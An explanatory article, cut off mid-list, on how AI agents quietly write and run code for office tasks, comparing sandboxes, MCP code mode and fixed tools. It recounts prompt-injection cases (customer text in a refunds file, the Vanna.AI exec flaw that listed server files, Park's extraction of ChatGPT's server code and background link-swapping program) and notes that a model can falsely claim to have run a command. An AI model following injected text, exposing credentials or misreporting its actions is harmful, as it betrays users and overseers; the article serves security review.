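# Hidden code execution in everyday AI agent tasks: data analysis, file handling and browser automation

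## What happens when an agent handles an ordinary request

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it has an answer or stops without one. Companies sell agents for office work that few people would call programming, such as summarising a spreadsheet, tidying a folder, looking something up on the web or filling in a form. An agent often does this work by writing and running a small program. This is hidden code execution, because the person who made the request usually does not read the program. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer code execution as a standard tool for their models.

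Software could answer plain-English questions about data before there were agents that write code. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (Al Awad, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) lists two such features, Tableau Ask Data and Power BI Q&A, as running no generated code. An agent that writes its own code can do whatever the programming language and the environment it runs in allow, and the wording of a request gives little indication of what that includes.

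### One question about refunds

In an invented example, a manager at an online household goods shop uploads refunds.csv, which has one row per refund and columns for the order number, the customer's name and email address, the product, the quantity and the reason, which the customer types into a returns form. She asks only which products are returned most. She doesn't need to mention code or name an operation, because plain commands such as "analyze" or "compare" are enough, according to OpenAI's *Extracting Insights with ChatGPT Data Analysis*.

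Her message goes first to the harness, the software around the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines it as the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. The harness passes the message to the model with a list of available tools, including one that runs Python.

The model now either answers directly or runs code. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, as of September 2026, the company's model, Claude, runs code for jobs such as data analysis and file parsing, and replies directly to simple arithmetic and conversational questions. Some systems make this choice in a separate step. Talk2Data, a prototype that Al Awad and colleagues built for managers and other non-programmers, first has the model classify each message as code or chat. Examples in the model's instructions guide the sorting. A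 request for a distribution is classed as code, and a question about which columns exist is classed as chat. Ambiguous messages are also classed as chat, because a chat reply carries less risk.

For the refund question the model chooses code, mainly because a program adds up thousands of rows more reliably than a language model does. It writes something like this:

```python
import pandas as pd

refunds = pd.read_csv("refunds.csv")
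refunds["product"] = refunds["product"].str.strip().str.lower()
totals = refunds.groupby("product")["quantity"].sum()
print(totals.sort_values(ascending=False).head(3))
```

The program loads a standard library for handling tables, reads the file, makes spacing and capitalization consistent in the product names, adds up the quantity for each product and prints the three largest totals. This is model-written code, meaning a program that the model writes during a task and that usually runs without a person having read it.

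The model cannot run the six lines above, because a language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Instead, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its input, in this case the six lines. Other software, belonging to either the application's developer or the model's provider, carries out the request and sends the result back into the conversation. The model reads the result and either makes another call or writes its answer. If the provider runs the tool, one request from the application can set off several rounds of code execution before any reply comes back, and the application takes no part in them.

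The program runs in a code environment, which is the process, container or machine that executes it. A container is a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. The environment is a sandbox if software outside the program limits the program's access to files, the network and system functions. In September 2026, Anthropic's own containers had no internet connection and only a fixed set of libraries. Each request got a new container unless the developer asked to reuse an earlier one. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a "fully sandboxed virtual machine", a simulated computer into which OpenAI automatically copies any file in the model's input.

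Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* reports on tests that the security company Trend Micro ran on ChatGPT's data analysis feature in 2024. Uploading a file, or asking something that needed code, started a container with a full Linux operating system. Inside it, a small web server exchanged files and code with OpenAI's other servers, and a Jupyter kernel (a program that executes Python piece by piece and remembers earlier results) ran the code. Uploaded files went into a folder named /mnt/data. The manager's question concerns two columns of her file, but the whole file is in the environment, including customers' names and email addresses.

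The program prints its result:

```
product
travel kettle    212
desk lamp        147
bath mat          96
```

The harness passes this text to the model, and the manager reads in a sentence or two that the travel kettle is returned most often, with 212 units, followed by the desk lamp and the bath mat.

This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on an interpretation that the manager didn't specify. "Returned most" could mean the most units, the most separate refunds or the largest share of units sold. The fifth line of the program counts units, so if one customer sent back a bulk order of forty lamps, the lamp total rose by forty. The share of units sold can't be calculated because the file contains no sales, so the kettle may top the list only because the shop sells so many kettles. None of this appears in the answer. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, as of mid-2026, tells users to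 review the generated code, its outputs and its assumptions before relying on a result. This is sound advice, but it is a lot to ask of someone who chose the product to avoid writing code.

A single question can also produce more than one program. Suppose the product column is really called "Item". The program stops with an error, and the error message goes back to the model, which writes a corrected version. OpenAI presents the model's ability to keep rewriting and rerunning failed code until it succeeds as a strength of its tool. The manager would see the same short answer whether the model needed one attempt or five.

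### An instruction in the file, a password nearby

So far, all the text that steered the model came from the manager or the developer. But strangers fill in the reason column. A customer could type a request into the returns form, addressed to any AI system that might later read it. If the model follows that request as though the manager had written it, this is prompt injection, where a model treats text in a document, page or message as an instruction from its user.

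The six-line program never prints the reason column, so the model would not see the sentence in that run, but this is not a reliable safeguard. Talk2Data gives the model a few sample rows and some representative values from the table with each question so that the code will fit the data. A model that prints the first rows of a file to learn its column names also sees cell contents. Since the model writes the code too, an instruction it reads in a cell can become part of the next program.

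How bad that would be depends a lot on whether the program can reach a credential, which is a password, key, token or login session that lets its holder act as someone. The uploaded file needs no credential, but the manager might instead connect the shop's cloud drive. In mid-2026, OpenAI let users attach files from Google Drive, OneDrive and SharePoint where their account allowed it, and ChatGPT then worked with the permissions of the connected account. Some software has to hold the login for such a connection, and its developers choose where to keep it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, describes an early design of the company's hosted agent service that kept credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote. An injected instruction then only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them. Anthropic responded by moving the tokens to a place the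 sandbox cannot reach.

### Fixed tools and code tools

The shop's developer could have answered the manager's question without any model-written code by building a tool called, say, refund totals, which takes a start date and an end date and returns the number of units per product. This is a fixed tool, meaning that its possible actions are known before anyone types a question. The model picks the dates, but it receives only a description of the inputs and, afterwards, the result of running the developer's code.

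With a code tool, the model writes the code, and the developer does not see it beforehand. A security reviewer can learn in advance that the input will be Python and what the environment contains, but not what the program will do, because the model has not yet written it. The same tool that adds up refunds could also overwrite the file or list everything else in the folder. In a 2025 comparison of its two kinds of tool, Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* gives automatic execution as the key characteristic of code execution, meaning that the model writes and runs the code without the developer stepping in.

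OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, gives a small example of the difference. An application needs to write some output to a file. If the developer gives the model a tool that runs shell commands (typed commands that control an operating system), the model can write the file, but it can also run any other command. A tool that only writes files would do the job with far less risk of damage. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* therefore advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where they can. Excessive agency is OWASP's term for the weakness that lets a confused or manipulated model take damaging actions. It ranked sixth on the 2025 list, and OWASP (2026) moved it up to third. Michael Bargury, of the security firm Zenity, which backs the project, said the new edition was the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident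 data.

A fixed tool is not always safer than a code tool. In another of OWASP's examples, a developer wants an assistant to summarise incoming email and picks a ready-made tool that can also send it. A malicious message then causes the assistant to forward private mail to an attacker, without using a code tool. Conversely, a program can do very little harm in a sandbox that holds one harmless file and has no network connection. Fixed tools are more predictable, because a reviewer can learn what they can do by reading their definitions. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about a code tool that way, so the limits have to come from the environment.

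### Three senses of "hidden"

People use "hidden" for three different situations here, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

"Hidden" most often means that the user does not see the code. The manager sees a sentence about kettles but not the six lines of code behind it. The code may still be available, however. According to the University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* guide in August 2026, staff and students could read the Python behind an answer by selecting "View Analysis" when that option appeared. Talk2Data shows its code to users by design. Google's service sends developers the code and its result as separate parts of the reply, and they can display both. Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* illustrates this reply format with a short number puzzle.

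How much protection this gives is less certain. Al Awad and colleagues argue that visible code builds trust because users can verify it, but they also concede that non-technical users, for whom they built the system, may miss silent errors. Their test measured accuracy and speed, and the best configuration got 46 of 48 tasks right (95.8%). It did not measure how many managers would unfold the code or notice that it counts units.

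Code can also be hidden from the developer because he never asked for a code tool. Suppose the manager follows up by asking whether the kettle's maker has announced a recall, and the developer has given the agent a web search tool for such questions. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (February 2026) announced that new versions of its search and page-fetching tools would write and run code to filter what they found, and that this would be on by default for its newest models. Anthropic's *Web search tool* confirms the arrangement as of November 2026. The developer adds search to the list of tools, and Anthropic automatically supplies the code environment whenever the filtering runs. The developer can turn the filtering off in a setting. Anthropic documents all of this openly, but a developer who upgrades the tool without reading the page may still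 think that search only takes a query and returns results. He is also unlikely to learn otherwise from the bill, since Anthropic charges nothing extra for running this code beyond the usual cost of the text that the model processes.

Last, code can be hidden from monitoring. A company may log every tool call its agents make and still have no record of what the code did, because the log stops at the outer call. In a sample record from Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the command is "python analyze.py", the output is a two-row table, and the return code of zero means the program finished without an error. The record doesn't show what analyze.py contains. When Claude creates such a file with the tool's own file editor, the program's text appears in a separate entry, so a log that includes commands but not file edits omits the program.

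The response can also leave out actions taken by the code itself. When Claude's code runs a web search, the response by default includes a record of the search, with a field identifying the code that made it. From the March 2026 version of the search tool onwards, developers can choose to omit these records once the code has finished. The setting is meant for applications that don't need the raw search results. If a team used it and took its audit log from the same response, the log would include the code that ran but no separate entries for its searches or their results.

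## Why agents write code for tasks that are not programming

Ordinary office requests contain steps that a language model does unreliably, slowly or at high cost, such as adding up a long column or repeating an operation on two hundred rows. Developers gave agents code tools because a short program does these steps well, not in order to hide anything.

Much of the research on why agents write code for other tasks starts from CodeAct, a design in which every action an agent takes is a piece of Python. The usual alternative is a tool call written in JSON, a text format for labelled data. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared actions written in Python, JSON and a fixed text format on 17 models.

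The first experiment tested whether models write code more accurately simply because their training data contain so much of it. Models made one tool call at a time, so code's ability to combine steps gave it no advantage. For most models, code did as well as the other formats or better. The advantage was clearer for open models than for commercial ones, several of which already handled JSON well.

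The second experiment used 82 tasks, in areas such as travel planning and finance, that typically needed several tools. Code had the best or joint-best success rate for 12 of the 17 models. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer rounds per task with code. Weaker models gained little from code. No open model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, and the best one did better with JSON than with code. All of these models are now obsolete, but Wang and colleagues' explanation for the gains doesn't depend on them. With JSON, a model has to make a separate call for every item in a list, whereas one program can loop over the list and feed each result into the next step.

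### A transcript that passes through the model twice

Agents often use external services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic launched in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. A year later, Anthropic proposed that agents write code to call these tools instead of calling them one by one.

Its main example is a request to fetch a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a sales lead in Salesforce, a customer database. With direct calls, the agent asks Google Drive for the document, and the harness places the whole transcript in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The model then has to write the entire transcript out again as the input to a second call, to Salesforce. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write,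 and providers charge by the token.

Cost is only part of the problem. A model copies text by generating it again, token by token, and it can drop a line or change a figure on the way. Anthropic warns that large documents may make such mistakes more likely. Arithmetic has the same weakness, since a model without a tool generates the digits of a total in the same way as any other text. The program that replaces the two calls looks roughly like this:

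```python
transcript = drive.get_document("sales meeting")
salesforce.update_record("lead 481", notes=transcript)
```

The word "transcript" is a label for the text, and the second line uses that label to pass the text on. The model can therefore write two short lines without reading the meeting transcript.

Anthropic's second example is a 10,000-row spreadsheet. The agent's program fetches the sheet, filters it and prints five rows, which are all the model sees. This saves a lot of context, but the model can't notice what the filter missed. If some staff mark unfinished orders as "pending" and others write "on hold", a program that looks only for "pending" leaves out the "on hold" orders, and nothing in its output shows that they exist. A model that read the whole sheet might catch the second label, but the sheet might not fit into its context.

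The best-known figure in the post, a fall from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes from loading fewer tool definitions. A model needs a tool's definition, which gives its name, purpose and inputs, before it can call the tool. Most software that connects to MCP loads every definition at the start, so an agent with thousands of tools can process hundreds of thousands of tokens before it reaches the user's request. Anthropic's alternative stores each definition as a file, and the agent opens only the files it needs. The company says this cuts token use by 98.7%.

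This is a worked example rather than a controlled trial. Anthropic did not report a set of tasks, the model it used or whether the answers stayed correct. It also describes the 98.7% as a saving of time but gives no timings. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, liked the idea but pointed out that Anthropic had published no working code for it. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, note that none of the industry write-ups on the subject reports a benchmark.

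Later the same month, Anthropic reported a smaller reduction in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). When the model called its tools from code, average token use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. These are still the company's own numbers, but the 37% is the better starting point for estimating savings.

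### Twenty expense reports in one program

The same post gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget for the quarter, when each person has between 50 and 100 expense items. With direct calls, the agent requests each person's expenses, which puts more than 2,000 items in the model's context, and the model adds them up itself. Alternatively, the agent can write a program that loops through the 20 people, adds up each person's expenses, compares the total with the limit and prints the names of the two or three people who exceeded it.

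Each call to the model takes between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds, and Anthropic counts at least 19 such calls saved. A program can also check whether a total is over the limit, or look every minute for a message in a chat channel, without calling the model each time. By November 2025, Anthropic was using this method in Claude for Excel so that Claude could read and change spreadsheets with thousands of rows.

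Code saves 19 trips only if the agent would otherwise request one person's expenses at a time. Many models can request several tools in one reply, which reduces the number of trips without any code, but this can fail when the list of calls is long. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison from the accounting firm PwC, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on increasingly long lists of calls in one reply. The model issued every call in lists of up to 70, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100, while a loop in code still made every call. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled 100 direct calls, so not every model has this limit. The instructions for writing code also take up tokens, so direct calls were cheaper in this test until about 26 calls, where the two methods cost the same.

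### One code tool for thousands of operations

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had published much the same idea in September 2025 under the name Code Mode. Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* describes software that converts the definitions of all connected MCP tools into functions in TypeScript, a programming language. The model then gets a single tool for running TypeScript and writes code that calls those functions.

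Varda and Pai think this works because models have seen code from millions of real projects, but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. They compare a model that uses tool calls to Shakespeare writing a play in Mandarin after a month of lessons. The evidence is mixed. Some commercial models already handled JSON well in 2024, and three of the OpenAI models that Patel and colleagues tested did 20 to 27 percentage points worse with code. These models kept writing the symbol for a line break where the program needed an actual line break, which crashed the program.

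The case for a single tool gets stronger as the number of operations grows. By early 2026, Cloudflare had made its entire programming interface, with over 2,500 operations, available through two tools. One runs code that searches the list of operations, and the other runs code that uses them. Carey reports in *Code Mode* that the two definitions take up about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if every operation had its own tool. No one would build the larger version, because its definitions would overflow the context of the leading models. A developer with a very large interface therefore has to choose between offering a selection of fixed tools, a way to search for tools, and code.

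This design also changes where code runs. According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns*, such a server supplies the environment for running model-written code, so an agent doesn't need its own. A company could therefore list every code tool in its own agents and still miss programs that those agents run on someone else's server. *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) announced in March that Cloudflare had turned on code mode for all its portals, which are gateways that combine several MCP servers. An agent uses it by connecting with an extra setting in the portal's address, and an administrator can turn it off.

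### What later tests found

Tests run outside the companies that sell the method have also found that it saves tokens, but gains in accuracy depend much more on the model and the task.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, fixed the analysis plan before running the main test, which is rare in this field. The test gave each of three open models 119 tasks in a simulated office with 42 tools for things like billing, chat, calendars and staff records. Writing code cut token use by 70% to 90%. Rai then removed only the short description of what each tool returns, such as whether the result is a list or a single record. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

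| Model | Direct calls | Code, with return values described | Code, without descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With the descriptions, two of the models did clearly better with code than with direct calls, while Gemma's gain was too small to be sure of. Without them, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code. This is probably because a model making direct calls reads each result before deciding what to do with it, whereas a model writing a program has to name parts of results it hasn't seen yet. If it guesses a name wrong, the program breaks or computes the wrong thing. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and used only simulated tools, so the effects may differ in size with real services.

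Patel and colleagues found that code matched or beat direct calls for 11 of 14 models, but its average across all 14 was slightly lower (77.0% against 78.6%) because the three models with the line-break problem scored much lower with code. The tools only repeated their inputs, so the test measured whether a model wrote the right calls, not whether it finished a real task.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared code with step-by-step tool calls on working MCP servers, using three older OpenAI models. Code needed fewer tokens, less time and far fewer rounds. Other language models, acting as judges, rated the results as similar in quality in most settings. Code did worse on some tasks that involved three servers, where the program left out a condition that a step-by-step agent could have discovered along the way. It also did worse on some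 open-ended work with text, such as summarising material from Wikipedia or Reddit, where what the agent reads first affects what it should look for next.

*E-Bench* (2026) tested models on tasks modelled on real products. It found that on tasks where models always chose to use code, a code tool sharply reduced the number of separate tool calls, often with better scores. Yang and colleagues studied programming tasks and limited two coding agents to a single code tool. The share of tasks solved changed by less than three percentage points. Costs fell in three of the four combinations of agent and task type, clearly in two of them, and appeared to rise in the fourth, where Claude had to write a script for every file edit.

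Together, these findings support using code for long, regular jobs, such as computing totals, filtering data and repeating an operation on many items. They give little reason to use code for a single lookup or for work that requires judgement after each result.

### The case for fixed tools

Anthropic says its own proposal adds work and security concerns that direct tool calls avoid, because someone has to provide a secure environment for the code, limit the resources it can use and monitor it. The company adds that code helps less with single calls, quick lookups that return little, and tasks where the model should consider every intermediate result.

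As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* goes further and recommends direct calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval. Suppose the manager of the household goods shop has an agent that can also pay refunds. With a direct call, it asks her to approve a refund of £40 on order 1182, and she can check that order. With code, it might ask her to approve a program that refunds every row where the reason mentions damage. She would have to read the program and know what is in the file to tell who will get money. OpenAI lets developers pause a program for approval at individual MCP calls, but a program that pays 300 refunds would then stop 300 times and lose most of the speed gained by using code.

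Fixed tools are also easier to review in advance. Cloudflare describes its second tool only as "Execute JavaScript code against the Cloudflare API", so a reviewer has to examine the permissions the user grants when connecting.

Developers can let an agent write code and still limit what that code can do. In Code Mode and in OpenAI's version, the program has no internet connection of its own and can affect other systems only through the tools that the developer allows. A reviewer can still list every kind of action the program could take, though not how often it will take each one, in what order or with which data. If the code runs in a full operating system with an open network connection, the reviewer can't make even that list. I expect this difference to account for most of the variation in security between code tools, and readers can't tell which kind a product uses if its description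 mentions only code execution.

There is less evidence on whether agents that use code are easier to attack. Felendler and colleagues identify sixteen kinds of attack and conclude that code gives attackers more openings. A small pilot by Rai found no increase in successful attacks, but it tested one model and used attacks Rai wrote. Neither study shows how often such attacks happen in practice.

### What "private" means here

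Anthropic also presents code execution as a way to protect privacy. Intermediate results stay in the code environment by default, and the model receives only what the program prints or returns. In the Salesforce example, the transcript never enters the model's context. Willison counts this among the benefits.

This is true of the model, but the program still has the whole transcript and can pass it to any tool or address it can reach. A model can write a program that sends every customer's email address to the wrong place without having seen any of the addresses, because it only needs to know that the file has a column called "email".

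If the company behind the model also runs the code environment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their hosted tools, the user's file is on that company's computers whether or not the model reads it.

Data can also reach the model by accident, as when a program prints a table's first few rows to check the column names. Error messages can pass data to the model too. When Python fails to convert text to a number, the message usually quotes that text, which may be someone's name or phone number if the columns in a customer file are out of line.

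For more sensitive data, Anthropic suggests that the software connecting the agent to its tools replace personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, with placeholders before the model can see them. The software restores the real values when the data goes into another tool call. This is stronger protection because it doesn't depend on the model writing careful code. But the software restores the real values in any call to a connected tool, including one the user never wanted. To prevent that, the developer needs separate rules about which data may go to which service. Anthropic says the same software could enforce them.

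Code Mode treats passwords and keys similarly. The program calls a function, and software outside the sandbox adds the key to the request. Varda and Pai say the model therefore "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". This seems right as long as the program can't escape the sandbox, and it prevents an attacker from copying the key and using it elsewhere. But the program can still make any request that the key and the available tools allow. For example, an agent connected to the shop's customer database may be able to download every customer record, even though it can't reveal the password.

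## Finding the code in data analysis

To judge a data analysis product, a reviewer needs to know what code it runs, where and under which user account the code runs, and how long the code and its data stay there. The answers differ widely between products that look the same on screen. Some products send model-written code to a separate environment hosted by a company such as OpenAI, Amazon or Google. Others run it inside the application, where it can do anything the application can do.

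### Why a chart needs a program

When the manager of the household goods shop asks for a bar chart of refunds by month, an agent usually writes a short Python program that counts the refunds in each month and passes the counts to a plotting library. The product then displays the finished chart. The agent uses code because an image generator could draw a plausible bar chart without basing the height of the bars on her data. ChatGPT makes its charts with code in this way, according to *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs.

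As of August 2026, ChatGPT could also show tables produced by Python as interactive tables in the chat. But a model can type a small table as ordinary text, so a table alone doesn't show whether code ran. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT uses Python for "some" data analysis tasks.

An agent can analyse data without the user supplying a file. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) describes asking ChatGPT to show him Los Angeles air quality over the last 20 years. ChatGPT found a spreadsheet of air quality statistics on the web, downloaded it into its container and began analysing it in Python.

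Uploading a file can also run code. In June 2024, Trend Micro uploaded an Excel file with a link in one of its cells. ChatGPT's Python environment tried and failed to read the file, and the user saw only a generic error message. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, the full paper on these tests, Park describes this as a vulnerability that OpenAI had patched by December 2024. He shows a failed read and a badly handled error but does not demonstrate data theft. A reviewer who looks only at the code shown with ChatGPT's answers could miss the code that runs on upload.

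### Inside ChatGPT's container

Park's paper also describes in detail where ChatGPT's code ran at the time. OpenAI created the containers with Docker and managed them with Kubernetes, which starts and stops containers across many machines. The containers ran Debian 12, a version of Linux, and model-written code ran under an account named "sandbox". According to Park, only root, the account with full control of the system, could access the container's web server folder. The restriction can't have been complete, because he also got ChatGPT to compress the server's source code and let him download it.

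Park learned much of this by asking ChatGPT to list its folders and running programs. A user can make a similar check by asking a product to run a harmless program such as this:

```python
import getpass, os, platform
print(getpass.getuser())
print(os.getcwd())
print(platform.platform())
```

It prints the account name, the current folder and the operating system. This output is better evidence than the model's description of its environment, which may be a guess. The model could also invent the output, so the user should look for a log. Willison recommends opening ChatGPT's activity panel, which records the commands and their results. He says the model can falsely claim in its reply to have run a command, but it can't fake the entries in that panel.

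A check like this goes out of date quickly. By January 2026, Willison had found that ChatGPT could run commands in Bash, the usual command language on Linux, and programs in ten languages besides Python. These features worked on a free account, and he could find no documentation for them. One of his screenshots shows that root owned a folder ChatGPT had just created, which suggests that at least some commands now ran as root. If so, account permissions no longer separated those commands from other programs in the container, though the container would still separate them from other users.

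As of August 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's Python environment could not make external web requests. Willison likewise found that the container couldn't make direct outbound requests, but outside material could still enter it in two ways. The container could install Python and JavaScript packages through a proxy, an OpenAI server that supplied them on request, and ChatGPT had a separate tool that downloaded files from the web into the container. The manager's refund data could therefore end up in the same folder as a stranger's spreadsheet and be read by a package that neither she nor OpenAI wrote. A documented block on outgoing traffic also doesn't guarantee that data stays inside, since the security company Check Point has found a leak in ChatGPT's environment.

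Code can keep running after the answer appears. Park found no restriction on programs continuing in the background. His test program watched the upload folder and replaced the links in any Word or Excel file that arrived. Ending the session would have stopped the program, but he says sessions could last several hours.

ChatGPT has also run Python in the user's browser. Park found this when testing Canvas, a ChatGPT feature for editing text and code. Canvas ran the Python using WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run programs written in many languages. Files existed only in memory, and the code could reach the internet, which the data analysis container could not. The home folder was named /home/pyodide, after the browser version of Python, so the short program above would probably have distinguished the two environments. A reviewer therefore has to ask about a particular feature, because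 an answer about "ChatGPT" may not apply to all of its features.

### Environments that developers rent

A company that builds its own analysis product can rent an environment for running code. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter. AWS's *Session management* and *Resource management* describe it. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* describes Google's equivalent, and Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* explains how Google separates one customer's code from another's. The table compares these services, as their makers documented them between May and October 2026, with what OpenAI, Park and Willison report about ChatGPT.

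| Environment | Network access | Libraries | How long state lasts | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data analysis | No direct requests, but packages and web files can enter through OpenAI's tools | ChatGPT can install more | Several hours in Park's tests | A conversation launches a container |
| AgentCore Code Interpreter | Depends on the mode: Amazon S3 storage, the public internet or a company's private network | Large preinstalled set | 15 minutes by default, 8 hours at most | One small virtual machine per session |
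| Google Code Execution | None | Fixed list with no additions | Up to 14 days, adjustable | Each sandbox is isolated from the others and from the host machine |

AgentCore's most restrictive network mode is called Sandbox, but code in that mode can still exchange data with S3, Amazon's file storage service. The permissions that the developer attaches determine which files the code can open there. BeyondTrust (2026) reported that Sandbox mode also let some other outgoing traffic through until AWS fixed the problem.

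A reviewer with access to the company's AWS account can look up the mode. AWS supplies a ready-made interpreter with the ID aws.codeinterpreter.v1, which has the most restrictive settings. Any other interpreter is custom, and the NetworkMode field in its definition is set to SANDBOX, PUBLIC or VPC (virtual private cloud, a company's own private network within AWS). AWS notes that changing this field in its template system for setting up cloud resources replaces the interpreter, so a reviewer who recorded the old ID should check again after a change.

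OpenAI also rents environments to developers under the name Code Interpreter. According to OpenAI's *Containers*, as of May 2026, each container's network policy is either disabled or an allowlist of domains. A developer can list the company's containers and see the policy for each.

A list of libraries gives some idea of what model-written code can do easily, but not of what it can connect to. AWS's *Pre-installed libraries* includes software for connecting to PostgreSQL, MongoDB and Redis databases and to AWS's own services. Google's list includes requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, but code in Google's sandbox can't use it for that because the sandbox has no network access. In AgentCore, this kind of library can fetch web pages once a developer selects Public mode.

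Reviewers should also look for code in languages other than Python. AWS's *Runtime selection* lists JavaScript and TypeScript as well, so a monitoring rule that looks only for Python could miss some programs.

AWS ends an AgentCore session once the configured time has passed, whereas in late 2026 OpenAI ended a Code Interpreter container after 20 minutes without use. Any operation on the container, even looking up its details, restarted the count. An application that regularly checks on its containers could therefore keep a customer's file there much longer than 20 minutes. OpenAI gives this limit for its developer service, and ChatGPT may use a different one.

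Google's 14-day limit matters most for follow-up questions. If the manager's program loads the refunds table on Monday, the table can still be in memory the following week, along with the customers' names and email addresses. This lets the agent continue where it stopped, but a mistake or a malicious change from Monday can also affect the next week's answer. The developer can set a shorter limit.

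Ending a session may not delete everything. AWS says it cleans up a session's data when the session ends, but it also gives a 30-day retention period for "session data". It doesn't explain how these statements fit together. A company that handles personal data should ask AWS what it keeps for those 30 days.

The services also separate customers differently. AWS gives each session a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor share, memory and files. A virtual machine normally has its own kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary containers on the same machine share a kernel, so a flaw in it could let code cross from one container to another. The marketing terms don't make this difference clear, since AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* calls the same service a "containerized environment".

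None of this protects users from each other if the developer puts them in the same session. OpenAI's developer service lets the application choose the container for each request. If the shop's developer used one container for all staff to save time, a program written for the warehouse manager could read a file the payroll clerk uploaded. A reviewer therefore needs to check both how the provider separates sessions and when the application starts a new one.

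### Libraries that run the code themselves

Google Cloud tells developers that a script written by an agent should run in a sandbox, and not in the trusted environment where the agent's own software runs. Some popular analysis libraries have done what Google advises against. In simplified form, their method is:

```python
chart_code = ask_model("Write Python that charts this table.")
exec(chart_code)
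```

Python's built-in exec function takes text and runs it as code inside the program that is already running. The operating system gives permissions to a process as a whole, so the model's code has the same permissions as the developer's. The chart code runs under the account that started the application, and it can read the application's files, use its network connection and look up passwords in its memory or settings. It also has no session that expires, so if the application is a web server that runs for months, any changes the code makes in the server's memory can last for months too.

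This design is practical because the table is already in memory, so the developer doesn't have to copy data anywhere or pay for another service. An analyst who uses such a library alone, on her own laptop and data, also takes a much smaller risk than a company that puts a question box on its website.

Vanna.AI, a Python library that turns plain-English questions into database queries, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the shop's developer uses it for an internal dashboard, and the manager asks how many refunds the shop paid each month. In the version that the software security company JFrog examined in 2024, the model would first write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the database would run it. Vanna would then send the model the question, the query and the names and types of the resulting columns, ask for Python code to chart the result, and run that code with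 Python's exec function.

NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail* confirms that charting was on by default. Vanna instructed the model to present even a single value as an "Indicator", a chart type that displays one number. The manager could ask how many refunds there were in May, see one number and have no reason to think that the application had just run a Python program to show it.

*When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes how JFrog's researchers looked for a weakness in the database queries and found one in the chart generation instead. An instruction in the user's question could pass through the SQL step and change the Python that the model wrote for the chart. In the researchers' demonstration, the altered program listed the files in the application's folder. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-5565 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

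Another researcher found the same flaw independently, and it received a second number, CVE-2024-5826. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, identifies the lack of a sandbox as the root cause and warns that an attacker could gain full control of the server. It rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

Giving Vanna a database login that can read but not change data, a common precaution for database tools, would have helped only partly. The login prevents the SQL from deleting anything, but the Python runs in the application, where the login doesn't limit what the code can do to files or other services.

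The charting request contained the table's column names but none of its cells, so text that a customer typed into the returns form would not have reached this step directly. The danger came mainly from people who could type questions to Vanna. That could be a large group, because developers could offer Vanna through a website or a Slack bot.

Vanna's maintainer responded by publishing a hardening guide, according to JFrog, which left developers to make the changes themselves. In May 2025, Snyk's *Code Injection Affecting vanna package* (2024) still listed every version as affected. Anyone who uses the library should search the installed version's source code for `exec` and check what text reaches it.

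PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables, has a similar history. CVE-2024-12366 describes a flaw that let attackers run arbitrary Python through the library's prompt. Its maker, SinaptikAI, added security settings and an optional sandbox that runs the code in a Docker container. Where the code runs therefore depends on whether a company's developers turned the sandbox on.

Putting the whole application in a container protects the rest of the machine, but the model-written code still runs in the same container as the application's data and passwords.

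### Questions that settle the design

A reviewer can put these questions to a vendor or to the company's own developers:

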